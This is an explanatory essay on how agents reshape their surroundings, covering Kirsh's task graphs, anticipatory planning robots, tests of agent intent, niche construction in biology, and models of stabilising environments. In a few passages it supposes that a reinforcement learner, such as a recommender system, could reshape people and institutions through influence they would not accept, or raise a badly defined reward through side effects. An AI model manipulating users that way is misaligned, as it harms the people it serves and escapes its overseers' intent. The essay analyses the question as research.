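# How agents reshape their surroundings to make their goals easier, and when this becomes unwanted influence

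## What does it mean for an agent to reshape its surroundings?

People, animals and machines can reach a goal by adapting to their surroundings or by changing them. A cook adapts to a kitchen through years of practice, and changes it before a busy evening by putting pans on the stove and chopped onions within reach. In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1995) drew on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and sorted such arrangements by time scale. Over months, a short-order cook keeps the kitchen stocked with the tools the job regularly requires. When someone orders a mushroom omelette, the cook lays out the eggs and cut mushrooms. During the rush, the cook leaves a knife or fork beside the ingredient to use next, as a reminder.

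The cook is an *agent*. An agent is any organism, person or program that selects actions according to how well they serve a goal. The agent's *environment* is everything outside it that determines what its actions lead to. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) defines an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A goal is a subset of the states. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, so it describes what an agent does but not how the agent does it.

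A program can learn a policy through *reinforcement learning*. It observes the state, acts, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it is doing. By trial and error, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual objective as the sum of expected rewards, not the next reward alone. Laying out knives brings a cook no immediate reward, but it can raise the total for the evening. A *myopic learner*, trained to value only the immediate reward of an action, has no such reason to lay out knives.

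Uncertainty has a measure too, called *entropy*. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If the whisk is as likely to be in the sink as in the drawer, p is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the cook puts it back in the drawer nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if the cook always puts it back, the entropy is zero. A whisk that always hangs in the cellar also has zero entropy, but it takes more effort to fetch because the cook has to use the stairs, so it matters whether an experiment measures entropy or effort.

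An agent *reshapes* its surroundings when it changes them in a way that makes its later tasks easier or harder. For example, a cook who leaves dirty pans on every burner has reshaped the kitchen, because the next meal will be harder to cook.

### A task as a graph

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, Kirsh lists three ways a creature can improve its fitness: adapt to its environment, migrate to a new one, or adapt the environment itself. Part of this contrast is older. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference on cybernetics, distinguishes "Darwinian" adaptation, in which organisms change their own structure, from "Singerian" adaptation, in which they change their environment, as people do with agriculture and architecture. Changing the environment helps because no body is good at everything. An animal built for speed on flat ground will probably be clumsy on rocks, but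 if it can make a path through them, it can cross with the body it already has.

To analyse such changes, Kirsh isolates the *task environment*, the part of the surroundings that bears on one task, and represents it as a directed graph. The points are states, the arrows between them are actions, and certain states count as success. Each arrow has a weight, which might measure the action's time, energy or risk. An agent performs the task by following arrows from the starting state to a successful one.

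Suppose a cook needs flour, salt and sugar from the pantry and can carry one jar at a time. If the order does not matter, the graph has four states in a row, for zero, one, two and three jars on the counter, connected by three arrows that each represent a trip. Giving the cook a tray changes the graph by adding an arrow from zero jars to three, which cuts the shortest path from three trips to one. Now suppose the cook has no tray and the jars look alike, so the cook has to remember which is which. Labeling the jars gives the cook less to remember but does not change the graph, so the cook still makes three trips.

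Tools like the tray are one of several ways to change the graph. Kirsh describes New Caledonian crows that bite hooks from living twigs and use them to reach insects in holes. Routine maintenance is another way, because it lowers the chance of ending up in an awkward state. Kirsh also includes avoiding hard cases, as when a beaver passes over a stream that would be difficult to dam, and scouting ahead. In his example of scouting, a lion can attack a herd at once, for an expected return of 4.5 units, or first climb a hill to see how the herd is positioned, which raises the expected return to 5. The climb is worth making if it uses up less than half a unit.

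These last two examples are not reshaping in the sense of changing the surroundings. The beaver that moves on leaves the stream as it found it, and the lion on the hill has changed only what it knows. Kirsh counts both because his graph represents the cases an agent will face and the returns it can expect.

The labels on the jars improve what Kirsh calls *cognitive congeniality*. They reduce the number of mental operations a task requires and the effort those operations take, without changing the task's graph. His clearest illustration is a game in which two players take turns picking cards numbered one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the cards are laid out as a magic square, where every line of three adds up to 15, the game becomes tic-tac-toe, which is easier to play even though its graph is the same. He also reports that people who had to count 30 mixed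 coins without touching or pointing got the total wrong more than half the time. The error rate fell to about 35% when they could point and about 20% when they could move the coins. In a pilot study, people looking for the longest of 20 sticks took over 55% more time and made more than three times as many errors when they could not touch, point at or rearrange them. These are small demonstrations, but the coin result is hard to explain by physical effort, since nobody has to move a coin to count it.

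Engineers now do something similar for software. *EnvOpt* (2026) looks for ways to reorganise a folder of files so that an unchanged AI agent can work there using fewer resources. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) found that notes and tools prepared before the tasks were known reduced later effort but sometimes misdirected the system that relied on them.

Kirsh separates actions internal to a task, which move the agent along the graph, from external ones, which alter the graph or make it easier to think about. A weakness of this distinction is that it depends on how the analyst defines the task. Fetching the tray is external if the task is to carry jars by hand, but internal if the task is to carry them with whatever the kitchen offers. Kirsh accepts this, because he considers a task environment a theoretical construct that can be tested only by how well it explains behaviour. Anyone who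 wants to show that an agent has reshaped its task should therefore define the task beforehand. The choice of task also affects whether a change looks like an improvement. A chimpanzee that leaves a good nutcracking stone where it will next be useful saves itself a search, but the stone may also alert predators, which matters if the task includes avoiding them.

### Regularities that agents make

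Machine learning depends on the world being stable enough for past experience to be useful. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, pointed out that much apparently natural regularity exists because somebody imposed it, often to make learning and planning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, turned this into an engineering proposal, in which an agent that acts in the same world for a long time can rely on regularities that are "created and maintained, rather than discovered".

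For example, the plan "take a glass from the cupboard" works because people keep putting glasses back there. If they stopped, the plan would need extra branches for the sink, the table and the dishwasher. A learner that only discovers regularities would work out how often the glasses are in each place and prepare for all of them, while one that stabilises its surroundings by returning glasses to the cupboard has less to learn. An agent's predictions can therefore improve because it knows more or because its surroundings have become simpler. A rising accuracy score doesn't show which of these happened, which makes experiments harder to interpret.

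Agre and Horswill extend the idea from single agents to shared customs. They use the word *lifeworld* for an environment described in terms of the customary ways of acting in it. In a hospital, for example, nobody can see whether a surface is sterile, and constantly checking every patient for infection would be impractical. Staff instead follow conventions, so they don't have to work out how to prevent infection each time they treat a patient. They wash, wear masks and disinfect every surface on schedule, even if it is already clean. They treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin. They would go on washing their hands even if the hospital temporarily had no patients.

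Agre and Horswill also built Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. At each tick of its clock, Toast picks some food that is already cooking, looks up the next action in a table, and performs it, or first cleans a tool if the action needs a clean one. It stores no plan and no memory of what it has done. In one version, it relies instead on the convention that eggs on the counter or in the pan are being cooked and eggs in the refrigerator are not. Agre and Horswill prove that agents following simple rules of this sort reach their goals as long as the conventions hold. If someone put a spare egg on the counter, however, Toast would treat it as part of an order. Toast benefits from the convention and helps maintain it, but the programmers chose it; Toast did not learn it from experience or foresee its use.

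### By-product, learned and planned reshaping

Toast shows why three claims need separate evidence: that a system changes its surroundings, that it gains by doing so, and that it does so because it gains. An *incentive* concerns only the second claim. It exists whenever a behaviour would raise a system's measured performance, even if the system never learns it.

Reshaping can come about in three ways. *By-product reshaping* is a side effect of something the agent does for other reasons. *Learned reshaping* persists because reward reinforced it or natural selection favoured it. *Planned reshaping* is a choice by an agent that foresees the benefit. For example, a program that practised over thousands of simulated evenings might learn to return the whisk to the drawer because evenings when it did so scored higher. This would be learned rather than planned reshaping if nothing inside the program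 represented tomorrow's search for the whisk.

Research on household robots has examples of the other two. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, describe a robot with orders to clear a dining table. The cheapest solution is to move the plate to the desk, which obstructs the desk and makes the later washing-up more expensive. The extra work is a by-product of planning one task at a time. Their alternative planner chooses the end state s that minimises

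cost of reaching s + Σ P(t) × cost of doing t from s,

where the sum runs over the tasks t that might come next and P(t) is the probability of each.

In larger simulations, Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024) found in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* that this kind of foresight cut costs by 5.38% in homes and 31.5% in a restaurant. When the robot could also prepare the rooms before any task arrived, the reductions rose to 40.6% and 42.5%. Their method doesn't count the work of preparation, so these figures show how much a prepared room helps, not whether preparing it was worth the work. In the homes, a planner that considered only the current task had an average cost of 260.1 per task. After preparation, its average fell to 155.7, close to the 154.5 of the planner with foresight. An agent can thus gain a great deal from reshaped surroundings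 without any foresight of its own, so a gain alone is poor evidence of why they were reshaped.

Changing what an action achieves gives better evidence of why an agent does it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, but a mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually there would start running left once it learned that the cheese had moved. Most trained programs stop learning when training ends, so the finished policy will go on as before even if the world changes. Because the training process is what adapts, an experimenter has to train the program again in a world where reshaping its surroundings brings no benefit. If the program no longer reshapes them, the benefit was producing the habit, but if it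 still does, the habit is probably a by-product of something else.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test whether an agent intends an outcome by asking whether it would still act if that outcome were guaranteed. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if the money were guaranteed, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed. He therefore intended to get the money, and the car's destruction was a side effect. In the kitchen, we could promise the cook that a porter will put every tool away. A cook who tidies to make tomorrow easier can stop at once, whereas one who tidies from habit may need many evenings to stop. So if an agent adjusts immediately to an unfamiliar situation, before any new reward has arrived, that is evidence of planning,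 though not conclusive, since broad training can also produce quick reactions that only look like foresight.

Researchers can look inside a system for evidence that it plans how it reshapes its surroundings. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a program that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in model for predicting what its actions would do. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers could tell from the program's internal activity which way it would later push a box from each square. These predicted pushes formed connected routes, and the program abandoned some routes that would not have worked. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the program's moves changed accordingly.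 Trial-and-error training can therefore produce planning, so knowing how a system was trained is not enough to tell whether its reshaping is planned. The study covers one type of network in one game, so it does not show that other trained systems plan.

The distinction between learned and planned reshaping concerns only how the behaviour arises, so it does not require deciding whether machines have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, a 2025 paper, notes that one legal definition of intent requires a desire, a belief and an action based on that belief, but does not mention planning. A learner that does not plan might meet this definition, depending on how loosely one reads "belief".

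An agent's surroundings usually include other people. Kirsh mentions supermarket managers who put large displays at the ends of aisles, which steer shoppers' choices without removing any products. Agre and Horswill mention adults who keep roach spray in a locked cupboard, out of a child's reach. Both arrangements affect what other people do, though few people would object to the cupboard. Such cases raise the question of whether goal-directed learners tend to change their surroundings in ways that reduce uncertainty and effort, as many organisms do in what biologists call niche construction. For some learners, such as a recommender system that selects the next video someone sees, those surroundings are people and institutions. A second question is when changing them becomes influence that the people affected would not accept.

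## What happens when organisms build their own conditions?

When beavers dam a stream, they change the conditions in which they and their offspring must survive. Biologists call this *niche construction*, the process by which organisms alter or choose their environments and so change the natural selection acting on themselves or others. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. In niche construction theory, a population's *niche* is the sum of the selection pressures on it.

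*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) traces the idea to the biologist Richard Lewontin, who pointed out in the 1980s that organisms help to make the conditions they adapt to. The biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction", and in 2003 he, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman set out the theory in a book. The new claim was that niche construction ranks beside natural selection as a cause of evolution. Nobody disputes that niche construction happens, and Darwin had already described how earthworms change the soil.

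The definition is very broad. Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues (2013), in *Niche Construction Theory*, include everything from nests and webs to the metabolism of bacteria, and they note that the effects can help or harm the organism that causes them. Effects count even if the organism didn't evolve to produce them. In the Negev desert, snails eat lichens that grow inside rocks, and the soil this produces supports a whole ecosystem. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of research on microbial communities, notes that almost anything an organism does could count, so many biologists reserve the term for traits that evolved to modify the environment. This makes the term more precise, but biologists who use it this way must first show that the trait evolved because modifying the environment benefited the organism.

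An organism can also change its conditions by leaving. A lizard that moves from a hot rock into the shade lowers the temperature it experiences without cooling the rock. Odling-Smee and colleagues count this as niche construction because it changes the selection acting on the lizard. *How Individualized Niches Arise* (Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues, 2022) instead uses separate names for changing an environment (construction), selecting one (choice) and adjusting one's own body or behaviour (conformance). Only construction reshapes the environment. The three are similar to the options Kirsh listed for a creature trying to improve its fitness.

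The theory also distinguishes construction that cancels out a change from construction that starts one. Insulating a nest is *counteractive* niche construction, since it protects chicks from temperature swings that would have happened anyway. *Inceptive* niche construction introduces something new, as when people began to keep dairy herds and adults had milk to drink. An insulated nest makes a chick's surroundings more predictable, but a new food or habitat may make an organism's surroundings less predictable, at least for a while. Evidence of niche construction is therefore not automatically evidence that organisms reduce uncertainty.

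Some changes outlast the organisms that made them. Young beavers, for example, can inherit a dam, pond and lodge as well as genes. This is *ecological inheritance*, in which altered conditions act on later generations. Unrelated organisms can also inherit these conditions. Nile monitors, which are large lizards, lay their eggs in termite mounds, where the termites regulate the temperature. Because such changes can build up or fade slowly, models predict that populations will respond to them after a delay and may keep evolving in the same direction after the cause has gone. Human rules and markets can also outlast the people who made them.

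### What biologists have to show

*Under niche construction* (Matthews et al., 2014) proposed criteria for testing these ideas, which Laland and colleagues reduce to three. To show that niche construction occurs, a biologist needs evidence that an organism significantly changes its environment and that the change alters the selection pressures on the builder or another species. To show that it affects evolution, the biologist also needs evidence that at least one population has evolved in response.

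Laland and colleagues acknowledge that for many familiar examples, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet demonstrated such a response. Microbes are easier to study because they evolve quickly. In evolution experiments, microbes frequently adapt to changes that organisms have made rather than to the conditions around them, according to *Mutations in filamentous bacteriophages spark eco-evolutionary feedbacks in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a 2026 paper on a bacterium and the viruses that infect it.

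The criteria apply whether or not the builder benefits. A building habit may spread through a whole population for reasons other than its benefits. In some models, the habit changes the environment so that selection favours a different trait, and the habit spreads because the same individuals tend to carry both.

*Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, a small fish in Lake Tanganyika that lives in empty snail shells, illustrates how hard the criteria are to meet in the wild. Where the lake floor is sandy, each group digs out its shells and piles the sand into walls around its territory, which leaves the floor covered in craters. On nearby patches, where shells form a continuous layer with little sand, the fish are too small to rearrange anything. The fish rarely travel more than two metres to a new home, so most of them probably spend their whole lives on one type of bed.

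In *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History*, Bose, Dunster and colleagues (2025) expected the walls to help dominant males control shells, and therefore mates, which would strengthen sexual selection. They took genetic samples from 835 fish on a bed with walls and 466 on a bed without, and used them to match young to their parents. None of their four measures of selection differed significantly between the beds. For example, the variance in males' relative reproductive success was 2.57 with walls and 2.05 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

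Predators were present for 11.2% of the observed time over the continuous beds, compared with 7.1% over the beds with walls. Males on the continuous bed matured at an average length of 2.00 cm, compared with 2.18 cm where there were walls, and females also matured at a smaller size. This fits the theory that animals in greater danger should breed sooner at the expense of growth. But the beds also differ in sand and shell density, so the walls may not be the cause. Bose and colleagues also don't know whether the populations have diverged genetically or whether each fish simply grows to suit its bed. They would have to raise fish from both beds in the same conditions to find out. The fish clearly reshape the lake floor, but the evidence that this changes selection is weak, and nobody has tested for an evolved response.

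### Is selection steadier where organisms regulate conditions?

Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader test in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, using published measurements from wild populations. Laland and Odling-Smee, two of the theory's main advocates, co-wrote the paper.

Their measure was the *selection gradient*, which describes how strongly a trait affects an individual's success when other measured traits stay the same. Researchers estimate it by fitting an equation of the form

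w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error,

where w is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average fitness, and each z is a trait measured in standard deviations from its mean. The coefficient β₁ is the selection gradient for the first trait. Suppose this trait is leg length in chicks and its gradient is 0.2. If two chicks are otherwise alike but one has legs a standard deviation longer, its fitness will tend to be higher by a fifth of the population's average. A negative gradient would favour shorter legs.

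If parents keep a nest warm, a cold spring should do less harm to small chicks, so selection on size should be weaker and differ less between cold and mild years. Clark's team looked for both effects in 1,045 selection gradients from populations measured in more than one year. They also had 257 gradients from species measured in more than one place, and a pooled set of 1,230 for comparing the strength of selection.

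Two coders sorted the gradients by what had caused the selection. They called a source constructed if it consisted mainly of things that organisms had made or chosen and kept within bounds, such as nests, burrows or preferred food. They called it nonconstructed if organisms had little or no influence on it, and mixed if both played a part. The coders worked independently, without seeing the gradients' values, and neither had published on the topic. They agreed almost perfectly, with kappa scores of 0.91 for the data over time and 0.95 for the data over space, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

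Selection varied much less from year to year when its source was at least partly constructed. The 99% credible intervals for the two groups (the ranges that the model gave a 99% probability of containing each group's true variation) did not overlap. The difference remained whether organisms had built something or only chosen it, whether the builder was the species under selection or another one, and when the team used only studies with selection gradients from both groups. The team also deliberately misclassified a random tenth of the data in each of 1,000 further runs, and the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of them.

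Selection from constructed sources was also modestly weaker on average. When the team combined constructed and mixed sources, the estimates partly overlapped with those for nonconstructed sources. The lower variation in selection from constructed sources reflected differences in its strength more than in its direction.

The main weakness is that there are few clear cases. Only 48 of the gradients repeated over time had a purely constructed source, and they came from three studies of three species. The comparison depended heavily on 463 mixed cases. The team had expected the variation over time in these cases to fall between that of the other two groups, but it did not.

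The evidence over space was weaker still. Selection seemed to vary slightly less from place to place when its source was at least partly constructed, but the estimates were very uncertain. Among only the studies that had both types of gradient, selection instead varied more where organisms had shaped its source. A lack of data may explain the weak spatial evidence. When Clark and colleagues repeatedly cut the temporal data to the size of the spatial set, the difference between the groups disappeared in 28% of cases.

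The theory predicts that selection may become stronger under inceptive construction, but the team found only eight such gradients, too few to analyse. The coders also counted a source as constructed only if organisms regulated it consistently, and classed it as nonconstructed if several species affected the surroundings in conflicting ways. The result is therefore good evidence that selection is steadier where organisms buffer their conditions, but it cannot show how often they do so. Buffering may also shift selection to other traits. Clark and colleagues point out that humans regulate their environments to an extraordinary degree but have still been under strong selection in recent times.

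### When building does harm

Organisms can also make their surroundings worse for themselves. In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* (2018), Ratzke and Gore grew 119 soil bacteria in a liquid containing sugar and urea, and nearly all of them changed its acidity. Among the four species they then studied closely, *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* makes the liquid more alkaline and grows better as a result. *Pseudomonas veronii* also makes it more alkaline, but grows best in acidic conditions. As its cells multiply, they alter the liquid so drastically that the whole population dies, which Ratzke and Gore call "ecological suicide". When they added a buffer, a chemical that slows the change in acidity, the population survived.

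Their model describes the growth of a population of n cells as

dn/dt = n (1 − n/K) (e^(−(p − p\*)²/σ²) − δ).

Here K is the largest population the liquid can support, p is the liquid's acidity, measured as the concentration of protons, and p\* is the acidity the species prefers. σ is how much deviation from p\* the species tolerates, and δ sets the maximum death rate. The last bracket is positive when p is close to p\*, so the population grows, and negative when p is far enough away, so the cells die. In a second equation, p changes faster when there are more cells. Two species with the same initial growth can therefore thrive or go extinct, depending on whether they push the acidity towards p\* or away from it.

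These changes also affect other species. *Lactobacillus plantarum* makes its surroundings acidic and grows better in acidic conditions, so when Ratzke and Gore put it together with *C. ammoniagenes*, whichever species was more abundant at the start wiped out the other. *P. veronii* killed both itself and *L. plantarum*. But *Serratia marcescens*, which can also kill itself by making its surroundings too acidic, kept *P. veronii* alive in a buffered liquid by pushing the acidity in the opposite direction. Ratzke and Gore stress that words such as "suicide" describe outcomes and don't imply that the bacteria have intentions.

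A meerkat's surroundings include the other members of its group. Dominant females attack pregnant subordinates and temporarily drive them out. The stress often causes the subordinates to miscarry, so the dominant females do most of the group's breeding. Trappes and colleagues call this *social niche construction*. Unlike *P. veronii*, the dominant meerkat benefits from what she does, and she harms her rivals by doing it.

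### A separate process, or a product of selection?

Such cases matter to the dispute over the theory's importance because they make it less obvious that niche construction tends to benefit the builder. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which Laland wrote with four sceptics, sets out where the two sides disagree. Its first example is lactose, the sugar in milk. All human babies can digest it, but only some adults can, and the genes that let adults do so are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming.

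Sceptics see farming's effect on human genes as ordinary natural selection. Farming changed people's diet, and genes that suited the new diet spread, just as other genes might spread after a change in the climate. Sceptics recognise four evolutionary processes, defined as those that change how common genes are: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift (random change). In their view, niche construction can cause selection but is not a fifth process.

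Laland replies that treating dairy farming as a background condition, like the weather, leaves out much of the explanation. There is no gene for dairy farming. People learned it, kept it up over generations and so steered their own evolution in a particular direction. He adds that many biologists long believed, wrongly, that the genes for digesting milk in adulthood had spread before dairy farming began. The sceptics answer that biologists could correct the order of events without any new theory.

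Sceptics of niche construction can describe a beaver's dam as an *extended phenotype*, Richard Dawkins's 1982 term for an adaptation that genes produce outside the body. On this account, genes for building good dams spread because beavers with good dams leave more offspring. Laland and colleagues object that this considers only how the dam affects selection on the genes for building it. The pond also changes selection on other traits, such as the beavers' social behaviour and vulnerability to disease, and continues to do so after the builders die. Dawkins's concept covers only changes that selection favoured because they helped the builders' genes spread. Niche construction also includes learned practices such as farming and by-products such as the snails' soil, which are not extended phenotypes.

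Much of this argument is about words. Both sides accept that standard theory can be used to study niche construction and could in principle make the same predictions as niche construction theory. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, a 2017 paper, repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that advocates of niche construction theory attack a "straw man", since biologists have long known that organisms affect selection. The argument continues, but *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, notes that both sides agree on the essential point that selection on a niche-constructing lineage depends partly on what the lineage did in the past. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, treat genes, bodies and environments as parts of one network of causes, in which an organism can improve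 its match with its environment by changing either itself or the environment.

One factual disagreement is whether niche construction usually benefits the builder in the short term. Laland thinks it does, because organisms that altered their surroundings at random could not stay alive, and because selection or learning would remove habits that did harm on average. The sceptics reply that niche construction includes every effect an organism has on the world, and that nothing in the process filters out the harmful ones. They give the example of parasites whose competition for a host's resources kills it sooner.

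Laland's argument is convincing for habits that soon affect the individual responsible. But it relies on selection and learning to weed out bad changes, which is close to what the sceptics say. That process can also fail. In Ratzke and Gore's flasks, all the cells share the same liquid, so a *P. veronii* cell that altered it less than its neighbours would probably have died with them anyway. We should expect organisms to improve their surroundings where something weeds out bad changes and the organism making them bears enough of the consequences for that to work.

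### From organisms to learning machines

Reinforcement learning has a filter of this kind, since a program keeps the habits that bring it more reward. Like selection, this can lead a program to reshape its surroundings in useful ways without foresight, but the program doesn't need to have offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, a 2026 simulation study, found that altering the environment can matter even for things that do not reproduce. A program's changes can also outlast it. If one version leaves a folder well organised, a later version may benefit.

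Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants and has no goal, whereas people define a reinforcement learner's reward and may define it badly. A change that the learner makes to its surroundings might therefore raise its reward without helping it survive or benefiting the people around it. The evidence from Clark and colleagues concerns organisms whose ancestors went through many generations of selection, a history that a newly trained learner lacks.

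Learning can also work within a single lifetime. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* (2017) distinguishes changes to the selection acting on a population from changes to the conditions in which an individual develops. A learning program is more like the developing individual, because its effects on its surroundings change what it learns next. It can also try the same situation many times. Suppose a program controlled the acidity in one of Ratzke and Gore's flasks and was rewarded according to the number of living cells. If it learned from total reward over several days, a few population collapses could teach it to slow the cells' growth. A myopic learner, which considers only immediate reward, would not have this reason to slow growth.

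## When does changing the world pay better than adapting to it?

Suppose an agent has to walk around a ditch every time it fetches food. It could build a bridge, which would take 20 steps of work and save 5 steps on each trip. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the bridge survives each trip with probability 0.9, the agent saves 5 steps on the first trip, an expected 5 × 0.9 on the second, 5 × 0.9² on the third, and so on. The total is

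5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 steps,

so the bridge is worth building. If the probability of survival is only 0.7, the expected saving falls to about 17 steps, and the agent should keep walking around.

Patience matters in the same way. Reinforcement learners usually *discount* later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones. If the agent values each trip's saving at 0.8 times that of the trip before, and the bridge survives each trip with probability 0.9, the total is 5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 18 steps. This agent won't build the bridge, though a more patient one would. Building breaks even when the survival probability times the discount equals 0.75. A myopic learner counts only the 5 steps saved on the first trip, so it wouldn't build even an indestructible bridge.

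A bridge that saves more steps than it takes to build may still be worse than adapting. Suppose the agent could instead use 4 steps to find a better path around the ditch, which would save 2 steps per trip and last as long as the bridge. With survival at 0.9 and no discounting, the bridge saves a net 30 steps and the path saves 16. With survival at 0.8, the bridge saves 5 and the path saves 6. Building takes more steps at the start, so it needs more stable surroundings to be the better choice.

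### Slowing the world down

The example treats the stability of the surroundings as fixed, but some agents can change it. *Constructing stability* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2024) models what happens when they do. In the model, a resource such as food is more likely to be on one side, left or right. In most of the paper's examples, it is on the favoured side about 60% of the time. At each step, the favoured side switches with probability 1/τ_E, so τ_E is the average number of steps between switches.

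The agent cannot observe the environment's bias directly. It takes a noisy measurement, ĥ, and combines it with its previous estimate, h:

h(t+1) = (1 − β) ĥ(t+1) + β h(t).

The number β sets how long the agent remembers its measurements. When β is 0, the agent uses only its latest measurement, and when β is 1, it never learns anything. When β is 0.9, a measurement loses about two-thirds of its weight in ten steps.

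Lee and colleagues measure how badly the agent's behaviour fits the environment with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the penalty in bits for using the wrong probabilities:

D = Σ p_E(s) log₂ [p_E(s) / p(s)].

Here p_E(s) is the true probability of finding the resource on side s, p(s) is the probability implied by the agent's behaviour, and the sum runs over both sides. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the true probabilities are 60% and 40% but the agent treats the sides as equally likely, the divergence is about 0.03 bits. If the agent reverses the true probabilities, it is about 0.12 bits, so an outdated belief can produce four times as much divergence as treating the sides as equally likely.

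This is why a longer memory is not always better. It averages out noise, but it also keeps the agent wrong for longer after each switch. When the environment changes slowly, the penalty for being out of date grows roughly as τ_m²/τ_E, where τ_m is the duration of memory, while the benefit of averaging grows only as the logarithm of τ_m. The best memory duration is therefore proportional to the square root of τ_E. If the environment becomes four times slower, the agent should remember for twice as long, and its mismatch will fall by about half. Slowing the environment therefore helps the agent, but less than proportionally.

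Lee and colleagues then let agents affect the probability of a switch, q:

q = (1/τ_E) × [1 + αv² / ((h − h_E)² + v²)].

Here h_E is the environment's true bias, and v sets how close the agent's estimate must be to have much effect. Agents with negative α are *stabilisers*, which slow the switching. Those with positive α are *destabilisers*, which speed it up, and those with zero α are *passive* and only learn. In this model, a stabiliser has to estimate the bias well before it can slow the switching much. The environment in one example switches every 5 steps on average if left alone. A strong stabiliser whose estimate is exactly right cuts the probability of a switch at each step from 0.2 to 0.01, or one switch every 100 steps on average. If it has the bias backwards, the probability falls only to about 0.19.

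Whether stabilising spreads through a population depends on who else benefits from it. Suppose a few passive agents join a population of stabilisers in a shared environment. The newcomers benefit from the stability without contributing to it, so the environment changes slightly faster and the stabilisers' memories become slightly too long for it. Passive agents with shorter memories are now better adapted and spread, which makes the environment change faster still, until no stabilisers remain. But stabilisers can also invade a passive population, so neither type takes over permanently.

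Stabilisers take over, however, if they can keep the benefit to themselves, as an animal does when it hides food. Those that slow change in their surroundings the most then do best. Destabilisers succeed only if they can force their competitors to live in the same disrupted environment.

These results depend on competition, in which an agent does worse if its rivals gain more than it does. A reinforcement learner trained on its own reward does not necessarily face such competition. If a bridge saves it more steps than it took to build, the learner gains from building it, even if others cross without having helped.

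*Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2023) uses an earlier version of the model that also penalises agents for complex memories, precise senses and the work of stabilising. It predicts that stabilising will evolve when brain tissue needs a lot of energy, the environment is variable, and organisms benefit from being able to represent many different states. When the penalty for stabilising is large enough, destabilisers do better. Under some conditions, a passive population evolves towards both stabilising and less precise senses, because the penalty for extra precision outweighs the benefit of a better fit. The 2024 version does not repeat the prediction about when stabilising evolves, and nobody has tested it on organisms. The model does show that a benefit from predictability is not enough to make stabilising spread.

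### Free energy and the dark room

A more ambitious theory holds that all organisms act to avoid surprise, and that niche construction is one way they do it. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) defines the *surprisal* of an observation as the negative logarithm of its probability. If a whisk is in its drawer nine times out of ten, finding it there carries about 0.15 bits of surprisal, and finding it missing carries about 3.3. The long-run average surprisal, about 0.47 bits, is the entropy.

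An organism cannot calculate surprisal directly, because it depends on causes in the world that the organism does not observe. According to the theory, organisms instead minimise a quantity called *variational free energy*:

free energy = surprisal + KL divergence of the organism's beliefs from the ideal ones.

The ideal beliefs are those the organism would reach by applying probability theory correctly to what it senses. A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal, and an organism that keeps its free energy low also limits its surprisal. It can lower free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting so that it senses what it expected. The theory treats adapting to the world and changing it as two ways of reducing the same quantity.

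Constant and colleagues give the example of people who cut across the grass in a park. Their feet wear a trail, the trail attracts more walkers, and later visitors no longer have to work out a route. The walkers don't need to know they are making a path, so this can be by-product reshaping. In a Brazilian forest, bearded capuchin monkeys crack palm nuts with stones and leave behind the stones, bits of shell and oily residue. These traces last for years and draw young monkeys to places where they can practise.

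Constant and colleagues also describe an organism and its niche as "inferring each other". They apply the same equations to both, so a lawn's changes count as "learning" about the people who walk on it, without implying that the lawn has beliefs in the ordinary sense. In a simulation of two songbirds, where each bird was the other's environment, the bird with vaguer expectations learned from the one with more precise ones. Similarly, soft ground takes the shape of a trail more readily than rock does.

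Constant and colleagues use this account to answer sceptics who say that nothing in niche construction filters out harmful changes. They argue that natural selection has shaped what organisms expect, so actions that fulfil those expectations should, on average, improve the fit between organism and environment. Exceptions can be fatal, as they were for the bacteria that killed themselves in Ratzke and Gore's flasks. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that they have so far considered only positive feedback and that much work remains to show that their account is valid.

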